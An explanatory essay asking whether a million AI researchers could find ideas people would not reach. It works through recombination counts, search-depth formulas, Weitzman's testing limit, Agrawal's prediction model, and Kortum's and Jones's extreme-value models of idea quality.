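# Can large populations of AI researchers search the space of ideas further than people can?

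## The question and its terms

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own AI systems for parts of their research, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and checking results. A system that does such work with little human help is an AI researcher, or agent. Many copies of an AI model can run at once, so a company with one good AI researcher can have as many as its computers will support. This raises the question of what a very large number of them could discover.

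Suppose a million AI researchers, each about as able as a good human one, work on a single field for a year. Some writers make the wider-search claim, that such a population would find valuable ideas that human researchers would not have reached. Others make the bounded-reach claim, that the population would end up with roughly human reach, however large it is, though it may get there sooner. Both sides can agree that a million researchers would produce a great deal of work, but they disagree about how good, or how unfamiliar, the best of it would be.

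### Ideas as combinations

Recombination means forming a new idea by joining existing ideas, methods or facts. The concept has a long history in economics. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which models the effect of AI on research and development, Joseph Schumpeter identified innovation with "new combinations" in 1934, and Martin Weitzman described the growth of knowledge in 1998 as a cumulative process of combining what already exists. *CHIMERA* (2025), a collection of recombinations that scientists describe in their own papers, includes both blends of concepts and cases where scientists take inspiration from a distant subject, as when a roboticist borrows from zoology.

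An idea space is the set of all candidate ideas that someone could form from a given stock of ingredients. It grows quickly as ingredients are added. Ten ingredients give 45 pairs, 120 triples, and 1,023 combinations of one or more ingredients in total. An eleventh ingredient raises the total to 2,047. Real fields have thousands of ingredients, and the same ingredients can often be combined in several ways, so their idea spaces are much larger.

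A search can be measured by its coverage or its reach. Coverage is the share of an idea space that a population has examined. Reach is the value of the best idea that the population can find and recognise, or that idea's distance from what is known. An idea that an agent generates but nobody recognises as good therefore adds nothing to reach. If a large team examines 40 of the 45 pairs described earlier and a small team examines five, their coverage is 89 percent and 11 percent. But the small team has the greater reach if its five include the one pair that leads to a cure for a disease and the team notices. High coverage makes a good find more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

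The number of agents is also a poor guide to coverage, since a million agents that all test the same idea cover only one. *AIM* (2026), on AI systems that search over research ideas, gives a related measure, the number of distinct research directions among the solutions a system has evaluated. By that measure, a hundred evaluations cover at most a hundred directions, and fewer if any repeat.

### How large the populations could be

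It takes years to train a human researcher, but an AI researcher is a program with a memory state, and a computer can copy both exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists such copying among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. Operators can also speed up, pause and restart such systems as needed.

In the same report, Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. They multiply three approximate yearly growth factors: 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They consider the estimate conservative but stress that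 each factor is uncertain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use similar trends to estimate that the "AI population", the number of copies that could run at a given level of ability, grows about 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 comes from more computing hardware for running models and a factor of 10 from running each model more efficiently. They estimate that there are about ten million human researchers and that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. Growing 25-fold a year, that population would match the ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

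The factor of 10 is the less certain part of this calculation. It rests largely on falling prices for AI services, which, as Genewein and colleagues point out, also reflect competition between suppliers. Still, the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate, since growing from 100,000 to ten million at 10 times a year would take two years instead of 17 months. It depends far more on whether AI systems reach the level of human experts, and on the trends continuing until they do.

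Populations of tens of thousands of AI agents already exist, though they are less capable than the researchers in the thought experiment. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. If that population grew 25-fold a year, it would pass a million in about 13 months. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic did not find Claude to be fully autonomous in any area of work it measured.

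### Three readings of human-level reach

The bounded-reach claim compares AI populations with people, so its meaning depends on which people, and on how long they have.

On the single-expert reading, human-level reach means how far one good researcher can search, and the claim looks too strong. Research institutions regularly solve problems that no member could solve alone, and a million AI researchers would be limited to one expert's level only if they gained almost nothing from their numbers or from working together.

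On the large-field reading, AI researchers must search further than a whole research field could over a long time. Genewein and colleagues make this standard usable in their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system whose abilities far exceed human ones across virtually all domains. Their rough yardstick is that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should need at most a tenth of the time.

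The thought experiment involves a similar amount of labour to this yardstick. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 researcher-years, and a million AI researchers working at human speed put in a million in one year. On labour alone, then, the AI population would roughly match a large human field in a tenth of the time, as the bounded-reach claim predicts. To go clearly further, it would have to search better than people do or run much faster. If each agent worked at ten times human speed, the population would put in ten million researcher-years in one year, twenty times the labour of the human field. The dispute is about whether that much extra labour would let it reach further.

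On the unlimited-time reading, the standard is everything humanity could find if it never ran out of time. This makes the bounded-reach claim nearly empty, because people with unlimited time could write out every possible text of a given length and check each one, or build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues discuss the superintelligence route and define their yardstick to rule it out for the human group. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, draws a similar distinction. Different kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks they are especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. If only eventual results count, even a system far beyond any living person has only human reach, and this standard can't be used to estimate what a million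 AI researchers would find in a year.

### The argument for bounded reach

The online essay *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis* states the bounded-reach claim directly. Its author's best guess is that "AI reaches pro-human level at research, but not superhuman". One reason is that faster reasoning does not speed up experiments in fields such as biology. Another is that ideas such as relativity came from rethinking a problem, and a more thorough search would not have produced them. The author also doubts that AI systems will acquire research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches will prove fruitful. At the end, the author concedes that a thousand copies of an AI running in parallel might come up with remarkable ideas more often through "sheer coverage", but does not know whether such ideas are common enough for search to find them.

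Other writers supply further parts of the argument. In full it has five premises:

1. Possible combinations outgrow any population of searchers.
2. Extra tries improve the best find only slowly.
3. Copies of one model explore the same regions of an idea space.
4. The limit on research is choosing and testing ideas, so generating more of them helps little.
5. Recombination stays within the concepts that people already have.

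Slow improvement from extra tries could support the conclusion on its own, at least where reach means value. How slow the improvement is depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, extreme values are very rare, and a thousand times more tries may produce a best idea that is only modestly better. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto distribution, extreme values are fairly common, and extra tries keep producing substantially better ideas. The premise also assumes that AI and human researchers draw their ideas from the same distribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to speed up research enormously, accept something close to this premise. Their model includes a "fishing out" effect, by which further progress takes more and more effort, and a "stepping on toes" effect, by which researchers working in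 parallel add less and less. However, both effects concern the pace of progress, not the quality of the single best idea.

Confinement to human concepts could also support a version of the conclusion by itself, if reach means distance from what is known. Genewein and colleagues call this confinement the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis they credit to Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of their report. On this hypothesis, systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new basic ones. Running more copies, or running them faster, would not remove such a limit. The systems would still have plenty to search, and an untried combination of familiar concepts might be very valuable. Human scientists do form new concepts, so if the hypothesis is right, an AI population could fall short of a human field at forming concepts but overtake it at combining them.

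The premise about choosing and testing holds in some fields and fails in others. This depends largely on the verifier, the procedure for checking whether a candidate idea works, such as a proof checker, a program's score or a laboratory experiment. The premise fails where verification is fast and cheap. It holds where verification is slow and expensive and AI researchers choose what to test no better than people do, so many more candidates would change little. AI companies provide some evidence of such bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as a further limit. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, as The Decoder reports. People still check the work at these companies, so the evidence may not apply to a population of AI researchers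 that does its own checking.

The remaining two premises need support. Genewein and colleagues state a limited form of the first, that brute-force search fails in virtually all realistic problems, even chess, however much computing power it gets. Their claim is about blind search, which tries combinations without knowing which are more promising. The work multiplies at every step by the branching factor, the number of options open at that step, so a much larger population gets only slightly deeper. But covering a small share of the possible combinations does not by itself limit a population to human-level reach. People have examined only a tiny share too, and a population could examine a thousand times as many and still have covered almost none of them.

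The argument from similarity between copies has a different gap. It depends on the effective number of searchers, meaning the number of independent searchers that would explore as much as the actual population does. For a million near-identical agents, this number could be quite small. *Bridging Distant Ideas* raises a milder worry, that human scientists who use similar AI tools may converge on similar research directions. But if all the copies crowd into a region that people have neglected, they may still find things that people would have missed. Similarity leads to bounded reach only if human researchers already search that region well.

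### The argument for wider search

The argument for the wider-search claim is that people have tried only a small part of the possible combinations, and that some of the untried ones are valuable in ways a searcher could recognise. AI populations can try many more combinations than people can, and can build on what they find, so they will probably find valuable ideas that people would not have reached. The vast size of idea spaces, an obstacle in the bounded-reach argument, is here a reason to expect that people have missed good ideas.

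Several authors come close to stating this outright. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) claims that AI gives researchers access to more of the world's knowledge and thereby exponentially expands the combinations open to them. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) describes innovation as a search through a combinatorial space and claims that generative AI speeds up this search by translating knowledge between fields. These are theoretical claims about access. A researcher who can draw on more knowledge has a larger idea space, but may still examine little of it and find nothing better than before.

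MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a more specific reason to expect AI researchers to find better ideas. Besides being more numerous, AI researchers could individually see ideas that human researchers miss. Humans specialise because a lifetime is short, but an AI researcher could be expert in many fields at once and carry an insight from one field into another where no human specialist would have thought to look for it. It could also work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

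*LLM Daydreaming* describes how part of such a search could work. A background process repeatedly draws pairs of concepts from a language model's memory. One model looks for non-obvious links between them, and another acts as a critic and filters the results. The links that survive go back into the memory, where they can be used in later pairs. Most pairs will lead to nothing useful, so the process depends heavily on the critic. If the critic cannot distinguish promising links from merely odd ones, the memory will fill with useless links, and the argument for a wider search will fail because it assumes that good ideas can be recognised.

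### Human-level systems at very large scale

Genewein and colleagues accept important parts of both arguments. They hold that brute-force search fails. They also consider millions or billions of copies of a human-level system running at once, each orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. Even if no single copy were cleverer than a person, they find it hard to deny that the whole would amount to superintelligence. By "human-level" they mean roughly the ability of a median person, which is below that of the good researchers in the thought experiment.

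These positions are compatible because human-level researchers would use roughly human judgement to choose what to try, rather than searching blindly, and could divide a problem into parts as people in companies and universities do. Genewein and colleagues also think it is a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. They apply this only to the thinking involved in research, since the agents would still have to run experiments and collect data.

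Genewein and colleagues think it likely that large enough groups of AI systems would be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", which could mean only that they do more work in less time, without having better ideas. Human groups gain from the diversity of their members as well as from their number, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical AI systems could gain in the same way. They also leave open whether such groups could handle a fairly narrow set of tasks or most of research and development.

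## How the number of combinations compares with the number of searchers

The bounded-reach argument starts from the premise that possible combinations outgrow any population of searchers. Whether they do depends on how many ingredients an idea combines. A researcher can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples from n ingredients. The number of sets of k ingredients is close to n^k/k! when n is much larger than k, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. There are 2^n − 1 non-empty sets in total. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples, but roughly squares the total number of sets.

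This last number soon exceeds what any population could search. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on economic models of innovation, 266 ideas have about 10^80 possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real fields can have far more than 266 ingredients. The same article reports that the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed subclasses. Most of those 10^80 combinations, however, join more than a hundred ideas at once, and the number of small combinations is much closer to what a population could search.

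### A million agents and a human field

Suppose a field has 100,000 ingredients, and a million AI researchers each screen one combination a minute, day and night, for a year. Screening here means quickly judging whether a combination deserves more work, which is much less than a full test. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the AI researchers make about 530 billion checks (5.3 × 10^11).

For comparison, suppose the human field has 10,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. They spend most of that time reading, experimenting and teaching, and each screens one new combination an hour, so together they make 20 million checks a year. The table assumes that neither population repeats a check until it has run out of new combinations.

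| Ingredients joined | Possible combinations | Covered by a million agents in a year | Covered by the human field in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^9 | all, about a hundred times over | 0.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 0.3 percent | one in 8 million |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10^18 | one in 8 million | one in 210 billion |

The agents make about 26,000 times as many checks as the people, but adding a fourth ingredient multiplies the number of combinations by about 25,000. The agents therefore cover quadruples about as well as the people cover triples. If both populations instead tried to check sets of every size, in a year the people could check every set drawn from 24 ingredients, and the agents every set drawn from 38.

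The gap between people and agents depends on the assumed pace. If people also screened one combination a minute during working hours, they would cover about a quarter of all pairs in a year, and the agents would make only about 440 times as many checks. A larger field of 50,000 people, working for ten years at one combination an hour, would cover a fifth of all pairs.

A tiny share of a very large space can still contain many good ideas. In a blind search, the expected number of finds is the number of different combinations checked times the proportion that are valuable. Suppose one triple in a billion is valuable and a searcher would recognise it. The million agents would then find about 530 valuable triples a year, while the human field would find one every 50 years. If only one triple in ten trillion were valuable, the agents would need about 19 years to find one. If one in 100,000 were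 valuable, the human field would find 200 a year without the agents. A larger population therefore makes the most difference when valuable combinations are too rare for people to find but common enough for the agents to find.

Nobody knows these proportions for real fields, but they probably fall as combinations get larger. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 model by Roger Koppl and colleagues in which people combine things at random. The model assumes that a triple is less likely than a pair to produce something new, and a quadruple less likely still. If so, searching larger combinations would take more checks and yield fewer finds per check.

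### How deep a blind search can go

Researchers often build an idea in steps, by choosing a method, then a material, then a way to measure the result. If there are b options at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. A blind search with M checks can try all of them up to the depth at which b^d equals M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

d = log(M) / log(b).

If the population becomes N times larger, it makes N × M checks, and the depth becomes

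log(N × M) / log(b) = log(M) / log(b) + log(N) / log(b).

If each step of a search has b options, N times as many searchers can go log(N)/log(b) steps deeper, however deep the search already was. With 1,000 options at each step, a million times as many searchers can go two steps deeper. If one searcher could reach a depth of three steps, a million could reach five, and reaching seven would take a trillion.

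The formula counts each ordering of the same ingredients separately, so its results differ slightly from the counts in the table, but the pattern is the same. With 100,000 options at each step, the agents' 26,000-fold advantage lets them search about 0.9 of a step further.

### Judging options in advance

The depth formula also shows that a search can get past this limit by trying fewer options at each step. Adding searchers increases depth only logarithmically, but depth is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the branching factor, so lowering that factor multiplies the depth. With a billion checks and 1,000 options at each step, a blind search reaches a depth of three. If the searchers can tell in advance that only 30 of the options are worth trying, the same billion checks reach a depth of about six. A blind search would need a billion times as many checks to get that far.

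Better judgement also makes additional searchers more useful. If it narrows the choice to 30 options at each step, a million times more searchers can extend the search by about four steps instead of two.

Discarding options at each step only works if the right one survives. If a searcher keeps the right option nine times in ten at each step, the chance of keeping it through six steps is about 53 percent. If the searcher keeps it only half the time, the chance is below 2 percent. A larger population that uses the same judgement will discard the same good ideas.

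Human researchers don't search blindly either. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations hardly ever enter an inventor's mind, as if the ideas that do had already passed an earlier examination. How people and AI compare therefore depends on the judgement of both. If the human field in the example considers 30 options at each step, its 20 million checks reach a depth of about 4.9. The million agents make 26,000 times as many checks, so with equally good judgement they reach 7.9. If their judgement is worse and they have to consider 300 options at each step, they reach only 4.7. They fall behind the human field once they have to consider more than about 235 options at each step.

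### Checking an idea before it is complete

A search can also take far fewer tries if the searcher can check partial combinations. A lock with five dials, each with 1,000 positions, has 10^15 possible settings, and a person may have to try all of them if it opens only when every dial is right. If each dial clicks at the right position, the person can set the dials one at a time, in at most 5,000 tries. In general, for a combination of d parts with b options each, checking one part at a time reduces the number of tries from b^d to about b × d.

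Some research gives feedback at each step, like a lock that clicks when each dial is set correctly. A programmer who wants a faster program can time it after every change and keep the changes that help. A plant breeder can keep an improved variety and cross it again. Such work does not need large numbers of searchers to reach a given depth. If a step has 1,000 options, 1,000 agents can test them all at once, and any others must wait for the next step or start a different line of work.

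Other ideas work only when complete. A carbon filament burns up quickly in air but can glow for a long time in a vacuum, so an inventor who tested filaments in air would reject a material that works in a finished light bulb. Mathematics lies between these cases. A mathematician can check that an intermediate result is correct, but a correct result may still not help complete the proof.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, describe this range using Stuart Kauffman's "rugged landscapes". Each combination is a string of ones and zeros showing which ingredients are included, and each ingredient's contribution depends on a certain number of others. If that number is zero, a searcher can improve the combination one ingredient at a time, and the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients. As the ingredients become more interdependent,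 the searcher more often gets stuck at a combination that no single change can improve, even though better ones exist. A large population can help here even without good judgement, because its members can start from many different combinations.

### Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

The stock of ingredients, treated as fixed so far, grows in practice because a successful combination becomes an ingredient for later ones, as the light bulb did for the desk lamp and the headlight. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds this feedback into a model of economic growth. In the model, researchers pair existing ideas, much as an agricultural station crosses plant varieties, and spend resources developing each pair. Some pairs succeed and join the stock.

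*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with numbers:

- The economy starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are viable, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas.
- The 149 ideas now form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. Testing these adds about 60 ideas.
- Growth looks roughly exponential for several periods and then explodes. There are 1.6 million new pairs to test in period 5 and 153 million in period 6.

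If each test costs a million dollars, the entire 2020 US economy of 21 trillion dollars could pay for 21 million tests a year. That is enough through the fifth period but far too few for the sixth. From then on, growth depends on the resources available for testing, not on the number of possible ideas. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing potential ideas into usable form.

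A much larger research population would raise this limit but soon reach it again. Suppose AI made testing a million times cheaper, so that the same economy could afford 21 trillion tests a year. Researchers could then test every new pair in period 6 and all 1.2 trillion in period 7. Period 8 would bring about 7 × 10^19 new pairs, over three million times more than they could afford to test. Cheaper testing would therefore allow only two more periods of complete coverage, but those periods would add about 12 billion viable ideas to a stock of fewer than 18,000. Weitzman's limit thus supports the premise about coverage, but researchers could still find enormously more ideas. The example counts all viable ideas equally, so it leaves open how much better the best one would be. That depends on how the value of ideas is distributed, which *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) examines.

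The calculation also assumes that the viable share stays at 1 percent. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder as they become more complex, and can become explosive if it gets easier.

Whether AI could make processing so much cheaper depends on what the processing involves. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides innovation into four stages: choosing a question, forming an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules at the design stage, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about two billion dollars per drug. In software, almost every stage happens on a computer, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

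Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages and concludes that a bottleneck at any one constrains the whole process. Strict multiplication implies a weaker constraint, because making design 1,000 times more productive would make the whole process 1,000 times more productive, however slow testing remained. Under Weitzman's stricter limit, a field that can run 1,000 trials a year will run only 1,000 even if it has a million good candidates. AI could then improve the results only by choosing better candidates.

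### Prediction as a guide to search

Agrawal and colleagues centre their 2019 model on this kind of choice. They treat AI as a prediction technology that can help researchers find relevant knowledge and predict which combinations of it will be valuable.

In the model, a researcher who has access to K ideas can form Z = 2^K combinations. K grows more slowly than the world's total stock of knowledge, because one person can master only a shrinking share of it. The researcher's discoveries in each period are

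β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ,

where β is a general measure of productivity and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can search the combinations. When θ is 1, discoveries grow in proportion to the number of combinations. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes β × log(Z), using the natural logarithm, and discoveries grow only in proportion to K. The researcher then gets no benefit from the combinatorial explosion.

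Small changes in θ have large effects. With β set to 1, a researcher with access to 20 ideas makes about 14 discoveries when θ is 0 and 30 when it is 0.1. Doubling access to 40 ideas doubles discoveries to about 28 when θ is 0, but raises them fivefold to 150 when θ is 0.1. Adding researchers has a weaker effect because total discoveries grow at most in proportion to the number of researchers, and by less when they duplicate each other's work.

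In the model, AI can therefore extend a search in two ways that don't depend on the size of the population. An AI researcher with expert knowledge of many fields would have a larger K, and one that predicts well would have a higher θ. Agrawal and colleagues find that a larger K makes a higher θ more valuable, and vice versa. Similarly, they find that if θ is above 0, two teams with no knowledge in common make more than twice as many discoveries after merging as either made alone.

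They are more pessimistic about the long run. They assume that θ falls towards 0 as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology. Under this assumption, better prediction speeds up discovery for a time but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, while better access to knowledge raises that rate permanently.

Agrawal and colleagues assume this pessimism about prediction rather than deriving it. They find the assumption appealing partly because, if θ stayed even slightly above 0, the growth rate would eventually rise without bound. The assumption still allows for AI to search further than people can. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that some fields may have too many combinations for human minds to search but not for artificial ones, and AI could speed up innovation in these fields for a while.

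*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a later paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, examines in more detail how prediction reduces the number of tests needed. A predictive model ranks the possible combinations, and researchers test the most promising first. Suppose 100 of a million candidates work. Testing them in random order takes about 10,000 tests on average to find the first success. If a ranking places 50 of the good candidates among the top 10,000, researchers who pick at random within that group need only about 200. The ranking then has the same effect as a 50-fold increase in testing capacity, provided that ranking a million candidates takes few resources compared with testing them.

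### Searching pairs in the background

Prediction works best when researchers already know what they are looking for. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes a background search to find connections that nobody would think to ask about. A critic would filter these connections by scoring each one for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Gwern expects this to work because recognising a good idea is often easier than producing one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than inventing it.

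Pairs are the only combinations that the million agents in the example can check completely, which takes about three and a half days. Gwern argues that larger combinations may not need a separate search. If any pair within a valuable triple looks interesting by itself, the system stores that pair as a new concept and can later combine it with the third ingredient. Suppose there are 100,000 ingredients and one pair in a million is interesting. Checking every pair would produce 5,000 stored links, and combining each link with every ingredient would take another 500 million checks. The total is 5.5 billion checks, about 30,000 times fewer than checking every triple.

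This is stepwise checking again, so it will also miss a triple if none of its pairs looks interesting. Gwern suggests that such triples may be too rare to matter, but offers no evidence.

The saving also depends on a strict critic. If the critic accepts one in a thousand useless pairs, it will store five million useless links alongside the 5,000 good ones. Combining all of them with every ingredient would take about 500 billion checks, nearly a year's work for the million agents.

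Gwern calls the cost of such a search the "daydreaming tax". Judging from how people think, he guesses that the background search might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use of the model, and that a good solution to one task might cost about 100 times as much as just running the model on it. Few ordinary users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he expects researchers and AI companies to be the main customers. Saving money by searching only the likely pairs may also be difficult, because the most distant connections could be the important ones. But in the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the further apart two ideas are, the lower the rate at which researchers who combine them make discoveries. That gives people a good reason to stay close to what they know, and it leaves distant pairs for searchers that can check them using few resources.

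In a forum discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one participant argues that AI systems could have insights faster than people because many copies can search different pairs of ideas at once. The participant limits this claim to fields where progress depends mainly on insight rather than experiments. Another participant is unimpressed by the early examples of insights from language models, and suspects that the models make many suggestions and people hear only about the ones that worked.

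The software engineer Sean Goedecke tried to build a similar system. He reports in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* that the models he used, which are now more than a year old, tended to produce vague links. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for instance, a model might suggest touch screens that use the networked nature of fungi, without a workable explanation of what that would mean. The results improved when he gave the system a specific problem and only mechanisms to combine. He also had to choose a problem he knew well, because he often couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in unfamiliar fields.

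Even supplying the ingredients was difficult. When Goedecke repeatedly asked a model for a fact, it kept drawing on a small set, so he had to request lists of facts one discipline at a time. The worked example assumes that the agents can draw on all 100,000 ingredients. If they kept using the same 1,000, they would have only about 500,000 pairs to check, or one in 10,000 of the total, however many agents there were. The prototype produced a few ideas that Goedecke found new and promising, but he was the only judge and did not measure how often it succeeded.

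## How much the best idea improves when more ideas are tried

The second premise of the bounded-reach argument is that trying more ideas improves the best one only slowly. To test this, economists treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of values. If K ideas are tried, the best one is the largest of K draws. Its value depends on K and on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly very valuable ideas become rare.

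### The best of many draws

Let F̄(x) be the chance that one draw exceeds the value x, and let Z be the largest of K independent draws. The chance that all K draws fall below x is (1 − F̄(x))^K. From this, Jones proves that as K grows, the distribution of K × F̄(Z) approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for any continuous distribution of draws. The chance that the next draw beats the current best is therefore about 1/K. Jones compares this to weather records. In a stable climate, each of K days is equally likely to be the hottest, so the chance that today sets a record is 1/K.

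If one population tries a million times more ideas than another, about a million of its ideas will be better than the smaller population's best. This is true whether the distribution of idea quality has a thin or a heavy tail, but the tail determines how much better those ideas are.

The table shows a typical value for the best of K ideas as K rises from a million to a trillion. This is the value that a single draw has a 1/K chance of exceeding.

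| Distribution of values | How the best of K draws grows | Best of a million | Best of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about √(2 ln K) | 4.75 standard deviations above average | 7.03 standard deviations above average |
| Exponential | ln K | 13.8 scale units | 27.6 scale units |
| Lognormal (the logarithm is standard normal) | about e^√(2 ln K) | 116 | 1,135 |
| Pareto with α = 2 | K^(1/α) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

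In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 2, a million times more draws make the best idea a thousand times better. The same increase adds 13.8 scale units to the best draw from an exponential distribution. For a normal distribution, going from a million draws to a trillion adds only 2.3 standard deviations. If men's heights followed a normal distribution exactly, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of a million men would be about 208 cm and the tallest of a trillion about 224 cm.

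The premise therefore holds for thin tails and fails for sufficiently heavy ones. But even a small improvement can matter a great deal if an idea has to pass a threshold to be useful. With thin tails, the best of a trillion draws scores only 2.3 standard deviations higher than the best of a million. If a treatment works only when it scores at least six standard deviations above average, however, a million draws have about a one in a thousand chance of producing one that works, while a trillion draws produce about a thousand.

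### Why Kortum needed Pareto tails

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) used this approach to explain why patenting stayed roughly constant while productivity kept growing, over forty years in which the number of people working in industrial research rose sharply. In its model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and a technique earns a patent if it beats every earlier one for the same product.

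An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), sets out the steps. Each researcher has ideas at a fixed rate. The hundredth idea for a product has a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far, and in general the expected number of records after I ideas is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I ≈ ln(I) + 0.58.

A million ideas produce about 14 records (ideas better than all earlier ones), and a trillion produce about 28. The rate of patenting can therefore stay constant while the number of researchers grows exponentially, for any continuous distribution of idea quality.

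A constant flow of patents produces steady percentage growth in productivity only under a stronger assumption, that the average patent improves on the existing technique by the same percentage no matter how good that technique is. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. With an exponential distribution, each improvement adds the same absolute amount on average, which is a shrinking percentage as productivity rises.

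Even with a Pareto tail, the gains can be small. In Kortum's model, productivity grows with the stock of past research raised to the power 1/α, and he reported in 1994 that estimates of this exponent were generally below 0.1. At 0.1, a million times as much research would make productivity only about four times as high. That figure is for average productivity across many products, so the best single idea in a field could improve by more.

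### How Jones gets growth from thin tails

Jones shows that thin tails can also sustain growth if the number of draws, K, rises quickly enough. He calls each combination of ingredients a recipe. N ingredients form 2^N recipes, counting the empty one, so evaluating all of them takes 2^N draws, and ln K is proportional to N. Since the best draw from an exponential distribution grows with ln K, doubling the number of ingredients doubles the value of the best recipe. If N grows by 2 percent a year, so does the value of the best recipe. With a normal distribution, that value grows with the square root of N, so it grows half as fast.

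The result holds for several other common distributions, but not for every thin-tailed one. With a lognormal distribution, growth speeds up without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model life expectancy, the tail is so thin that the best recipe improves by only a constant amount each year.

These distributions gave slow improvement in the table, but they give steady growth here because the number of draws rises much faster. Going from 100 to 200 ingredients raises the number of recipes from about 10^30 to about 10^60.

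### Who evaluates the recipes

Jones assumes that researchers learn the value of every recipe. In the simplest version of his model, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients per period and learns the productivity of every new recipe they make possible. When there are 20 ingredients, the next one adds about a million recipes. When there are 100, the next one adds about 10^30 but takes no longer to evaluate. The time needed per recipe halves with every ingredient and soon becomes practically zero. In a more general version, each ingredient can take more work to evaluate as the number of ingredients grows, but that work grows much more slowly than the number of recipes.

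The bounded-reach argument assumes that evaluating ideas takes more than a negligible amount of work, which greatly changes the result. In the simplest version of Jones's model, a million times more researchers evaluate a million times more ingredients in the same time. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, their best recipe is about a million times better. With the same distribution but a fixed amount of work per recipe, they evaluate only a million times more recipes, and their best recipe improves by 13.8 times the distribution's scale parameter.

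Jones anticipates the objection that nobody could evaluate so many recipes, and replies that perhaps only the good ones take time to evaluate. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Researchers can discard such recipes quickly, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining the billions of positions that a computer does. In the simplest version of the model, the number of ideas that improve on the best so far is constant per researcher, so researchers could keep up if only those ideas took time to evaluate.

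This reply is incomplete, because a hundred ingredients form too many recipes for anyone to reject them one by one. A million agents who each rejected one a minute would need more than 10^18 years. They would have to reject whole groups at once. For example, ruling out every recipe with both chicken and ice cream removes a quarter of the total. But that is only reasonable if recipes with shared ingredients have related values, and Jones assumes that each recipe's value is independent of the others. Under that assumption, a bad pair gives no information about the triples that contain it.

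Jones also points to patent data. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of record-setting ideas, while Jones's predicts that the flow grows exponentially. The US patent office granted about 40,000 patents to US inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Over the twentieth century, the number of "breakthrough" patents per year, meaning those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than 20-fold. Patenting also grew between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes.

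If patents count record-setting ideas, this is evidence that the number of draws has grown faster than exponentially, as Jones predicts. But it doesn't show that researchers evaluate every recipe, since better tools or better judgement could also have increased the number of ideas each researcher effectively considers. Jones warns that legal changes may have altered what a patent means, and the number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980.

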